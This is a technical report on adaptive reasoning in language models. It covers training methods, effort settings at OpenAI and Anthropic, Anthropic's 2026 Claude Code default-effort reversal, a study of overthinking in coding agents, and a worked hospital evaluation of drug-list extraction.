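The new method used 43.9% fewer tokens on average than the model that always reasoned, and its average accuracy rose by 3.6 points. AdaptThink, trained from the same starting point, saved almost as many tokens (39.9%), but its average accuracy stayed level. Neither method collapsed, so the main benefit of the two countermeasures in this comparison was higher accuracy.

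The 77.6% of answers counted as direct skipped the separate reasoning block, but they were not necessarily short. The model that never reasoned still wrote 1,890 tokens per problem on MATH-500 and 10,464 on the 2024 AIME, so total tokens measure savings better than the share of direct answers does.

### Rewarding doubt first and commitment later

Wang and colleagues prevented collapse by rewarding the token that selects the mode separately from the rest of the reply. The reward depends on its entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

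*entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)*

Here p is the probability that the model chooses to reason. Entropy is 1 when the two modes are equally likely, 0.47 when one has a 90% chance, and 0 when the choice is certain. Early in training, the reward is larger when entropy is high, so the model keeps trying both modes. Later, the reward is larger when entropy is low, so the model settles on one mode for each kind of question. The reward is also larger for the mode that has been more accurate on the question.

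Comparing the two modes' accuracy can mislead when the model has tried one of them only a few times. If 13 of 15 attempts with reasoning are right and the only direct attempt is right, the direct mode appears better based on one answer. Wang and colleagues therefore added a rule that favors the mode the model already chooses more often when both do well.

Another rule favors reasoning when both modes do badly and direct answers when both do moderately or very well. This rule is a human preference, although Wang and colleagues describe their method as free from subjective human bias. On ChartQA, a fairly easy test about charts, removing the two rules raised the share of questions on which the model reasoned from 24.3% to 39.9% and made it slightly less accurate.

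When Wang and colleagues rewarded certainty from the start, the model never reasoned. It scored 18.7% on OCR-Reasoning, a hard test about text in images, compared with 26.5% under the full schedule. Its score on ChartQA was only 1.3 points lower, so a developer who tests only easy requests could miss the problem. Rewarding doubt throughout also failed, because the model reasoned more often on easier questions (75.6%) than on harder ones (48.4%).

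The study also includes a same-weights comparison, in which the researchers forced the finished model into each mode:

| Test | Never reasoning | Always reasoning | Model chooses | Share with reasoning when the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.4 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 24% |
| CharXiv, describing charts | 82.6 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 11% |
| CharXiv, reasoning about charts | 55.2 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 27% |
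| OCR-Reasoning | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 62% |

This comparison is the best evidence of what the choice itself contributes, because the model had the same training in every column. Across eight tests, the model scored 0 to 1.4 points higher when it chose for itself than in the better fixed mode. The main benefit is that it reasons much less without losing accuracy.

### Qwen's changes of design

Junyang Lin, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen, recalls in his 2026 essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the team's ideal system would have decided from the prompt how much reasoning a request needed.

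Qwen3, released in April 2025, combined both modes in one model, but the user or developer chose between them. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the two largest models learned to reason first and then trained on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The smaller ones learned both modes by imitating the larger ones. Users could switch modes with a short flag in a message, and after the final stage of training the 32-billion-parameter model followed the latest flag 98.9% of the time. The models could also answer from unfinished reasoning when the software cut it short, although the team had not trained them to do this. With reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter model's scores in mathematics and programming fell during the later stages of training, with programming dropping from 68.4 to 65.7.

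Lin says the difficulty arises because the two modes need different training data. Companies that label or rewrite large numbers of texts want short, cheap replies in a strict format, while exploring several approaches helps with hard problems. If developers don't choose the mixture of data carefully, the reasoning becomes bloated and indecisive and the direct replies become less reliable.

ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reports that Alibaba abandoned the combined design in July 2025 and said it would train Instruct and Thinking models separately to get the best quality. Qwen released both kinds in three sizes. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, asked both models of one size to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. The Thinking model planned the position of every part but produced a worse drawing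 than the Instruct model.

The combined design returned in 2026. *Reasoning*, a guide from Together AI, which hosts open models, lists Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus as having both modes, with reasoning on by default. Developers using Qwen3.8-27B can turn reasoning off or select one of three effort settings, according to Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 27B*. Qwen lists the mode without reasoning for its largest open Qwen3.8 model as an extra feature of the version it hosts itself. All of these are controls for developers, rather than the automatic choice the team had hoped for.

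Developers should turn reasoning off with the model's official switch rather than by leaving it on and supplying an empty reasoning block. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the two methods on models that read images and video. For Qwen3.5, they produce identical prompts. For Qwen3.8-27B and several Gemma models, the prompts differ slightly, and accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty block.

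### Reasoning that continues in the answer

Even when developers turn reasoning off with the official switch, a model can still work through a problem in its visible reply. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and three sizes of Qwen3. The study compared six modes: reasoning on, reasoning off, and reasoning off with one of four additions to the prompt or reply. The additions were an instruction to think step by step, an instruction that allowed a short lead-in but no explanation, an instruction to answer without any reasoning, and the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. Gemini 3 Flash has no off setting, so the study used its minimal setting instead.

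They measured how many replies contained nothing but the answer, how closely any other text related to the question, and how many replies contained an explicit step of inference. A single relevant calculation counted as inference, but restating the question did not. GPT-5.5 judged whether replies contained inference without knowing which model or mode had produced them, and it agreed with human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

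The type of answer mattered more than the switch. The inference figures below cover all six models. The accuracy figures are averages for the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only models Lei and colleagues tested with a prepared opening.

| | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with inference, reasoning off | 5.15% | 45.57% | 99.69% |
| Replies with inference, told not to reason | 0.12% | 5.39% | 62.00% |
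| Accuracy, reasoning off | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy, told not to reason | 83.9% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy, opening supplied | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

The open-ended questions were all mathematics problems, so the difference could come from the subject. To check this, Lei and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions, all with numerical answers, in the other two forms. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B wrote out inference in 86.95% of its replies to the original questions. The share fell to 36.90% when the model only had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, and rose to 90.14% when it had to produce the answer without options.

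One of these questions is to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. When Qwen3-32B was told to answer without any reasoning, it replied only "yes" when asked whether the area was 50, and only "C" when given four options. When the question was open-ended, it still set up an equation for the width, found that it was 5, and gave the area as 50.

Lei and colleagues call this persistence thinking inertia. It is a defect for software that expects a bare number, but the visible steps also help keep the answers accurate. Suppressing them lowered accuracy by about 12 points on open-ended questions in the four models above, and forcing an immediate answer lowered it by 51. Because of this persistence, many comparisons of reasoning on and off in mathematics mostly compare long working with short working, so they underestimate how much a model gains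 from working at all.

Training a model to skip reasoning could encourage it to reason in the answer instead. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by counting direct answers that contained words such as "Wait". In their larger model, the share of such answers rose from 0.9% to 4.2%. That is still small, but the count would have missed ordinary calculations, which don't contain those words.

### Deciding after a few quick answers

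A model trained in these ways has to choose before it writes anything. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the model try quick answers first. They worked with small Qwen3.5 models on mathematics problems that include pictures. These models often got stuck in loops or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so the 2-billion-parameter model scored 40.1% with reasoning and 44.2% without it.

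Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds two small classifiers, or probes, that read the numbers the model computes internally as it writes:

1. The model gives up to four direct answers, and one probe estimates the probability that each is right. The software adds up the probabilities for matching answers and stops when a total reaches 2. Three matching answers with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would be enough.
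2. If no answer reaches 2, the model reasons once. The other probe regularly estimates the chance that this attempt will finish with the right answer, and the software abandons it if the chance falls below 11.8%.
3. If the reasoning finishes, its answer adds 1 to the total for that answer, and the highest total wins. If not, the software discards the reasoning and asks for up to four more direct answers.

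The method raised the 2-billion-parameter model's score to 57.3%. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 73.7%, up from 68.3% with reasoning, and slightly outscored a reasoning model more than twice its size.

Much of the gain comes from asking the model several times. A majority vote over eight direct answers alone brought the smaller model to 54.5%. The method used about 22,100 tokens per problem, compared with 13,600 for reasoning on every problem, so it improves accuracy but doesn't save money. It also works only for developers who can read the model's internal values, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer.

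Still, the probes are evidence that a model's internal state contains information about whether an answer is likely to be right. Tan and colleagues trained them on one set of problems and used them unchanged on five others. The 2-billion-parameter model's average over all six sets rose from 60.0% with reasoning to 66.7% with the probes. On one of the five, a test of visual logic, the simple vote did better than the probes. All five sets involve reasoning about pictures, so the result doesn't extend to tasks such as writing or advice.

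### From mathematics to other work

Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues trained only on mathematics, then tested their models on other subjects:

| Model and test | Accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy, model chooses | Answered directly | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, 1.5 billion parameters, MMLU | 35.7% | 42.2% | 16.4% | −38.8% |
| AdaptThink, 7 billion parameters, MMLU | 63.4% | 63.6% | 16.4% | −31.9% |
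| Xu and colleagues, GPQA | 47.5% | 50.4% | 31.3% | −51.0% |

The models wrote much less without becoming less accurate, but the choice of mode explains only part of the reduction. If AdaptThink's models had skipped reasoning on 16.4% of typical MMLU questions and otherwise written as much as before, their replies would have become about 15% shorter. The same calculation gives 21% for GPQA. At least half of the reduction therefore seems to come from a general tendency to write less, which carries over to new subjects more easily than judgment about when to reason.

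MMLU and GPQA questions also resemble the training problems because they have one correct answer and often become easier with more working. Many of the tasks on which reasoning does harm differ from the training problems. A model that has learned to reason when a question looks hard would probably reason at length about the trivial counting puzzles of Gema and colleagues. A reward for solving mathematics problems also doesn't teach the model to recognize an unanswerable question, or to skip reasoning when the request bans commas.

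Training on the intended kind of work seems to help, since the document models of Wang and colleagues learned to reason much more often on hard image questions than on simple descriptions of charts. A company could collect thousands of questions with checkable answers for reading invoices or assigning billing codes, but this would be harder for legal advice or letters to patients. All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger commercial models that now choose when to reason at length.

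## Effort settings and the lowered default in Claude Code

Large commercial models that choose for themselves when to reason still give developers one control, the effort setting. Levels such as low, medium and high don't fix the amount of reasoning, and in late 2026 even the highest levels don't guarantee that a model reasons before it answers. Developers who don't choose a level get a default, which the company can change. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and five weeks later it began to reverse the change because users had complained.

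### OpenAI's effort levels

OpenAI lists seven effort levels (`none`, `minimal`, `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`), but many models support only some of them. GPT-6 Luna accepts `none`, so it can answer without reasoning, while GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject requests that use it. The rejection is inconvenient for developers who want instant replies, but the error is easy to notice.

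OpenAI recommends low effort for extraction, classification and routine rewriting, and medium or high for diagnosing a problem or working through code. It advises using xhigh and max only where a developer's own tests show a gain that justifies the wait and cost. Recent models also have a "pro" mode, in which the model does more work before it returns a single answer. The effort level applies within that mode, so two requests at high effort can differ greatly in price if only one uses pro mode.

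Setting a high effort level doesn't force a model to reason. According to the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, GPT-5.6 treats the effort level as a ceiling and may use no reasoning tokens on prompts it judges to be easy, even at higher levels. It could judge a parent's short question about a child's dose of medicine to be easy, so a developer who set high effort to protect such users might still be giving them answers without any reasoning.

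The same level can also mean different things on different services. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, converts the level into a token budget for models that need one:

*reasoning budget = cap on output tokens × share for the effort level*

The reasoning budget is 50% of the token cap at medium effort and 80% at high, and it always stays between 1,024 and 128,000 tokens. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, medium effort allows 5,000 reasoning tokens. If the developer raises the cap to 40,000 to make room for longer replies, medium effort allows 20,000.

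### Anthropic's effort levels

Anthropic's current models use adaptive reasoning, which the small models in the previous section learned through reinforcement learning. Developers choose an effort level from low to max, which Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes as a signal about behavior rather than a strict token budget. Anthropic also warns that no level guarantees reasoning on every request. Even at xhigh and max, Claude may skip reasoning when it only has to process a tool's result, and it tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. For an agent, these late requests can matter most, as in the example of the script that deletes a column of salaries sixty calls into a session.

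At lower effort levels, Claude not only reasons less but also makes fewer tool calls, writes less around them and goes straight to action. In long agent tasks at low effort, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check. An agent may therefore do worse at low effort because it never opened a file it needed, so comparing two effort levels gives weaker evidence about reasoning than comparing the same weights with reasoning on and off.

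Defaults differ from model to model, even within one company. The table combines Anthropic's documentation with the institute's.

| Model | Default effort | Can developers turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Medium | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Only at high effort or below |
| Grok 4.7 | High | No |
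| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Off | Already off |

Developers can also use a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" to encourage reasoning on one message, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. Anthropic advises setting the effort level first and adding such sentences only if the level alone doesn't produce the right behavior, because small changes in wording can alter the effect. On Haiku 5.5, asking Claude to answer directly doesn't reliably reduce reasoning, so Anthropic recommends lowering the effort for that message instead.

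### Token caps, caches and usage counts

Developers who want a firm limit on spending can cap the number of output tokens. Reasoning counts toward the cap, so a cap that is high enough for direct answers may cut off the reply when the same model reasons first. OpenAI suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. For agentic coding with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic recommends a cap of 128,000 tokens, the model's maximum.

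Both companies mark a reply that hit the cap. A developer who often sees this mark can raise the cap if the questions needed the reasoning, or lower the effort if the model was overthinking. The cap applies to each request separately, so it doesn't limit the total number of tokens an agent uses on a task with hundreds of requests.

Changing the effort level in the middle of a conversation can discard the prompt cache. Anthropic inserts the level into the prompt, so after a change the stored version of the conversation no longer matches. In Anthropic's example, the first request stores 3,546 tokens and the second reads all of them from the cache. The third lowers the effort from medium to low, reads nothing from the cache and stores all 3,546 tokens again.

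Storing the text again after a change of level costs little when the text is short, but a lot when an agent has a long history. OpenAI charges 1.25 times its normal input price for storing tokens on recent models. If a developer has to store a 200,000-token history again, it costs as much as 250,000 tokens of new input, perhaps to save a few hundred reasoning tokens on an easy step. Both companies now let developers attach a new level to a single message on some models, which keeps the cache intact.

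To find out whether a model reasoned, a developer has to check the usage data that comes with each reply. Both companies report the number of reasoning tokens in a field called `output_tokens_details`. In Anthropic's example, 312 of the reply's 348 output tokens were reasoning, leaving about 36 for the text the user reads. A count of zero means the model answered directly, whatever effort level the developer had set, so logging only the effort level isn't enough to tell whether the model reasoned. The count is available even when the developer hides the reasoning text.

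### From high to medium and back

Claude Code is an agent that reads, edits and runs code on a programmer's behalf. In February 2026 Anthropic added its new model, Opus 4.6, with high effort as the default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem Anthropic published on April 23, describes the company's response.

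In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter delays on most tasks. It also avoided the occasional very long waits and made users' allowances last longer, so on March 4 Anthropic made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic explained the change in a dialog in the program, and its *Changelog* (2026) called medium effort the "sweet spot between speed and thoroughness". The same update brought back the keyword "ultrathink", which let users request high effort for one turn. After users began to report that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic added notices at startup and made the effort level easier to change, but most users kept medium.

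That could mean most users were satisfied, but some had missed the announcement. One programmer, replying to Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, on the forum Hacker News, learned of the new default only after output quality collapsed. The programmer estimated losing perhaps a day of work. Suppose medium effort saved 32 cents per request, the figure from the earlier examples, and a lost day costs $500. That loss would cancel the savings on about 1,560 requests.

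Other users could not change the effort level even if they knew about it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Pro subscribers had no control over it in Claude's desktop app or in Cowork, a related product for office work. The March 4 release note mentioned only Max and Team subscribers, although by April the medium default also applied to Pro and Enterprise subscribers and to paying developers.

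Anthropic says it restored the high effort default on April 7 for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who paid by use, including through cloud providers. According to Anthropic's update summary *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026*, individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans did not go back from medium to high until that week, about seven weeks after the original change.

### Complaints with several possible causes

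The most detailed complaint was *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It covers 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, and Claude wrote it from the logs. Nolan summarizes its main finding as a shift from researching first to editing first. Claude read fewer files before changing the code, made more mistakes and needed more correction.

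One would expect this from lower effort, which reduces tool calls as well as reasoning. But the new default can explain only what happened after March 4, and the shift began in late February. The analysis estimated that the depth of reasoning had already fallen by about 67% before March. Most of the logs from January were also gone, so there was little data from before the decline to compare with.

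The analysis blamed another change, which hid Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that this affected only the display, and that saved sessions would lack the reasoning text even if the model had reasoned as much as before. He pointed instead to the new default and to adaptive reasoning, which had replaced fixed token budgets on February 9. If he is right about the display, the logs are poor evidence of how much Claude reasoned but still good evidence of how many files it read, because the change didn't hide tool calls.

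Five transcripts that Cherny read support the suspicion about adaptive reasoning. They came from a user whose every request had asked for high effort. Claude invented details in some of its replies, including a version number and a list of software packages. It had used no reasoning on those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts chosen because something went wrong can't establish how often this happens, but they show that high effort can fail to produce reasoning on requests that need it.

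Cherny suggested a temporary remedy, a setting that replaced adaptive reasoning with a fixed budget. One user reported a huge improvement, while another still got poor results. The post-mortem doesn't list adaptive reasoning among the causes of the decline, so people may have partly blamed the lowered default for failures that would also have happened at high effort.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had lowered the default effort because it was short of computing power. Anthropic denied this, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*. Nobody outside the company can tell what the motive was, because the same change shortened delays, made users' allowances last longer and reduced Anthropic's costs. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging why OpenAI removed automatic reasoning for free users.

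Some of ChatGPT's users complained about waiting, while many programmers preferred to wait for better work. Programmers notice many errors that a chatbot's users would miss, because the code fails when they run it. Complaints are therefore a better guide to the right default for a coding tool than for a general chatbot, though they come mostly from the people with the hardest tasks.

### Two other faults in the same weeks

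Anthropic found two further changes that had made Claude Code worse, neither of which concerned the effort level. They overlapped with the medium default for some users:

| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | March 4 to April 7, or to the week of April 20 for Pro and Max | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
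| Limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 |

Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, a session's cache has expired and the model has to process the whole history again. Anthropic wanted to reduce this processing by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made the program keep deleting it on every later turn. Claude kept working but lost track of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which probably explains why some users reached their limits sooner than they expected.

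This bug would be hard to spot in the usage data, because Claude could still reason at normal length on each turn. The reasoning disappeared only afterward, though if a user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the current turn's reasoning was lost too. The bug could also explain why people who had chosen a higher effort level were unhappy. Nolan quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set the effort to max and still found Claude sloppy and repetitive over two weeks.

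When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from its instructions one at a time and used a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. It attributes the damage to the instruction in combination with other changes to the prompt, but doesn't explain why it happened. Text between tool calls may serve partly as visible working, in which case limiting it would reduce accuracy for the same reason that accuracy fell when Lei and colleagues told models not to reason in their answers.

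Nobody can work out from the complaints how much harm medium effort did, because faults started and stopped on different dates for different users. Anthropic calls lowering the default the wrong tradeoff because users said they preferred better results, but it gives no scores for the two effort levels. The case is good evidence of what programmers want from a default, but much weaker evidence of how many more errors Claude made at medium effort.

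### What the tests missed

The internal tests detected a small loss from medium effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered. An average can easily hide a large loss on hard tasks. Suppose 90 out of 100 test tasks are simple edits that Claude handles equally well at both effort levels, and at medium effort it fails three more of the ten hard tasks. The average success rate falls by only 3 percentage points, but for a programmer who works entirely on hard tasks, it falls by 30.

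The other two faults went undetected for different reasons. The deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult to reproduce. Many employees were using a version of Claude Code for testing new features, not the version customers had. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and everyday use by staff. Anthropic then took more than a week to find the cause.

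InfoQ (2026) adds that the tests behind the length limits covered too little to reveal a drop of 3%. A test can also have too few tasks to detect a drop that small. Suppose two equally good versions each solve about 70% of tasks, and each attempts its own set of 500. Their scores will differ by 3 points or more about 30% of the time by chance. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces this noise, but a small real drop can still be mistaken for chance.

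Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the tool's instructions. It also promised to release any change that might make the model less capable gradually, leaving time for problems to appear before going further. It reset every subscriber's usage limits and opened an account on X to explain its decisions.

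Most of these measures address bugs and instructions. Gradual release is the only one that would clearly have helped with the default, and only if Anthropic had measured results on hard tasks during the trial. The company didn't promise to leave users' defaults alone, although Cherny had said that avoiding such changes was one of its principles. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and that several had canceled their subscriptions. A technology executive told LeadDev that the post-mortem was a constructive step but came roughly seven weeks after the first change.

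### Changes that nobody has to announce

Anthropic at least showed a dialog in Claude Code. Developers who use models directly can get a different amount of reasoning without any message. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a developer who has never set a level moves down one by changing the model name from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The documentation mentions this, but the program runs without an error.

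Setting the effort level explicitly protects users from a changed default, but the same level can produce different amounts of reasoning on different models. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so high effort doesn't produce the same amount of reasoning on both. Anthropic also describes Sonnet 5 at medium effort as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, so moving from high to medium while switching to a newer model may not reduce quality. In Claude Code, the default dropped while the model stayed the same, so the lower level did mean less effort.

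Companies can also change what an effort level does without changing the model or the setting. OpenAI did this in January 2026, when it accidentally shortened the Extended setting in ChatGPT. DeepSeek currently runs low-effort requests to V4 Pro at high effort, but has indicated that it will stop. When it does, developers who had already set low effort will get cheaper and probably less accurate answers.

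Defaults also differ in how much earlier reasoning a model can access. GPT-5.6 models carry reasoning over from earlier turns by default, but OpenAI's earlier models don't. Dropping earlier reasoning was a fault in Claude Code but is normal in some other products, so a developer who moves between them may not realize that the agent's memory works differently. Developers can notice such changes by running the same questions regularly, as the next section explains.

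### Does longer thinking produce better code?

In the post-mortem, Anthropic wrote that, in general, "the longer the model thinks, the better the output". The title of a study of coding agents, *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. The study tested 19 models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in open-source software. Each model acted as an agent that could read files, edit code and run tests.

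The one direct test of effort in the study supports Anthropic. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of the problems at low effort and 29.1% at high effort, while the total cost rose from $400 to $1,400. Each additional problem solved at high effort cost about 6.5 times as much as a problem solved at low effort. Under the decision rule, the extra cost is worth paying when an unsolved problem would take a programmer hours, but not when it would take a minute.

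Cuadron and colleagues use "overthinking" in a different sense from most of the studies described so far. They mean that an agent relies on its own predictions when it should act and look at the result. It may keep planning instead of acting, issue several commands without waiting to see whether the first one worked, or declare a task finished without checking. Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the record of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 10 for this behavior.

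On this measure, o1 overthought more at low effort than at high effort. The study's text reports a difference of 35%, but the published averages, 2.77 and 2.43, differ by only 14%. Either way, longer reasoning didn't make the agent pay less attention to its surroundings. A model that reasons briefly may be more likely to skip a check, a risk Anthropic also warns about with Haiku 5.5.

The warning in the title is based on a correlation. Among reasoning models, each additional point on the scale went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But this compares different models, and a weak model may score high on the scale and solve few problems simply because it is weak. The score also partly measures failure itself. The judge's instructions include an agent that ends the task without applying its fix as an example of a 10, and such an agent can hardly succeed.

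More usefully, Cuadron and colleagues also ran o1 at low effort two or three times on each problem and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score. The judge had no information about which attempts had worked.

| How o1 ran | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort, once | 21.0% | $400 |
| Low effort, best-scored of two | 27.3% | $800 |
| Low effort, best-scored of three | 30.3% | $1,200 |
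| High effort, once | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Three short attempts did about as well as one long attempt and cost slightly less. The saving may be smaller than it looks, since these costs are exact multiples of $400 and seem to leave out the cost of the judge. Using several attempts also requires the agent's owner to run them separately and discard the failures, which is easy when the agent is working on a copy of some code but impossible once it has sent an email.

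How the model issued commands mattered more than its effort setting. At high effort, o1 solved 47.7% of the problems with OpenAI's built-in tool-calling format and 29.1% without it. The format also lowered its overthinking score from 2.43 to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format alone explains such a large gain, because it raised o1's score on another tool-use test only from 36% to 41%. Still, a developer whose coding agent performs badly should check how it calls tools before paying for more reasoning.

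All of this concerns a model from December 2024, and comparing two levels doesn't show where the gains stop. Anthropic's advice on its newer models is more cautious than its general statement. Claude Fable 5.2 achieves most of the gain at high effort, and further gains are uneven. On Opus 4.7, max effort usually adds a lot of cost for a small improvement, and can cause overthinking on some tasks that require structured output. Gema and colleagues had already found that longer reasoning made earlier Claude models worse at simple counting. Longer thinking therefore seems to improve output on hard programming tasks at the levels where Anthropic changed its default, but that is a poor reason to set every request to max.

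## A worked test for one high-stakes task

A hospital choosing between reasoning and direct answering needs to test both on its own documents, and the average score alone can lead it to the wrong choice. Suppose a hospital receives 50,000 letters a year from outside clinics. A language model reads each letter and records every drug the patient takes, with its dose, unit and schedule. The model currently answers directly, and the hospital wants to know whether to turn reasoning on. The hospital and its figures are invented, but the statistical methods and published findings are real.

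### Defining severe errors first

The hospital starts by defining a right answer as one that gives the correct dose, unit and schedule for every current drug in a letter. Scoring each drug separately would give more cases, but a model that misreads a letter's layout often gets several drugs wrong at once, so those cases would not be independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a reading test with many questions per passage, where treating the questions as independent made the results look three times as precise as they were. The hospital avoids this problem by scoring each letter as one case and taking only one letter per patient.

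Two pharmacists then list the errors that count as severe:

- a dose at least twice as high as the right one, or at most half
- a wrong unit, such as milligrams for micrograms
- a daily schedule for a weekly drug
- a stopped drug recorded as current
- a missing insulin or blood thinner

If a letter says "methotrexate 15 mg on Mondays" and the model records 15 mg a day, the mistake could kill the patient. If the model moves a cholesterol tablet from evening to morning, the answer is also wrong but unlikely to hurt anyone. The pharmacists write the list before they see any results, so they can't reclassify borderline errors to favor one mode.

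The hospital also writes down its decision rules in advance. Reasoning can replace direct answering only if it is at most two percentage points less accurate and causes at most two additional severe errors per 1,000 letters. Because it costs more, it must also be clearly better at something. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends settling the approach before collecting data. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so the hospital has to choose its own limits.

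### Choosing the letters and fixing the settings

The hospital draws 1,000 letters at random from the past six months, solely as a guide to future letters. The US standards agency NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The hospital needs the second, so its margin of error has to account for which letters it happened to draw.

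The hospital looks closely at 5 letters, tunes the prompt on another 300 and leaves the 1,000 test letters alone until the end. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tuning a prompt on the same data used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The hospital spends equal effort on tuning for each mode, since a prompt tuned only for direct answering could put reasoning at a disadvantage.

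The hospital then holds constant the prompt, the exact model version, the effort setting, the token cap and the provider that serves the model. The provider matters because, according to the guidance, different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The hospital alternates between the two modes during the test so that an unannounced change by the provider would affect both.

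Each letter goes through the model five times in each mode, for 10,000 requests in total. The repeated runs cost little compared with the pharmacists' time. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to write the correct drug list for a letter, 1,000 letters take about 83 hours. However, the hospital can use each list to score all ten runs of that letter.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable next token, does not make one run per letter enough. Outputs still vary, for instance because of how the provider batches requests. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions. In one of Miller's examples, the change removes the noise between runs but triples the variance that remains. The setting may also not be available on the newest models.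 OpenAI, for example, tells developers to remove the temperature parameter from requests to GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on.

### Scoring without knowing the mode

The pharmacists write the correct drug list for each letter before anyone looks at the model's answers. A program compares every answer with that list, and the pharmacists then classify each mismatch as severe or not.

They do this blind, seeing each letter and its recorded drugs in random order, with no indication of the mode, the delay or the reasoning text. Otherwise, a pharmacist who expects reasoning to be more careful might judge its errors more leniently. Kaplan (2026) applies the same rule in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, where a language model acts as the judge and receives only the prompt and the response.

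The pharmacists also recheck a random sample of answers that matched the list, since a pharmacist and a model can misread the same line. The hospital then mixes in 50 answers with deliberate errors. If the scoring misses many of these, the hospital has to fix the scoring before comparing the modes. Kaplan used a similar check, including changes to the model already known to lower quality.

### The paired test

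The first run in each mode gives these results:

| | Right with reasoning on | Wrong with reasoning on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right with reasoning off** | 909 | 31 | 940 |
| **Wrong with reasoning off** | 37 | 23 | 60 |
| **Total** | 946 | 54 | 1,000 |

Reasoning fixes 37 letters and breaks 31, a net gain of six. McNemar's test checks whether that gain could be chance. It ignores the 932 letters with the same result in both modes, because they contain no information about which mode is better. If the modes were equally accurate, each of the 68 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test divides the imbalance by its typical size under chance:

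*z = (fixed − broken) ÷ √(fixed + broken) = 6 ÷ √68 ≈ 0.73*

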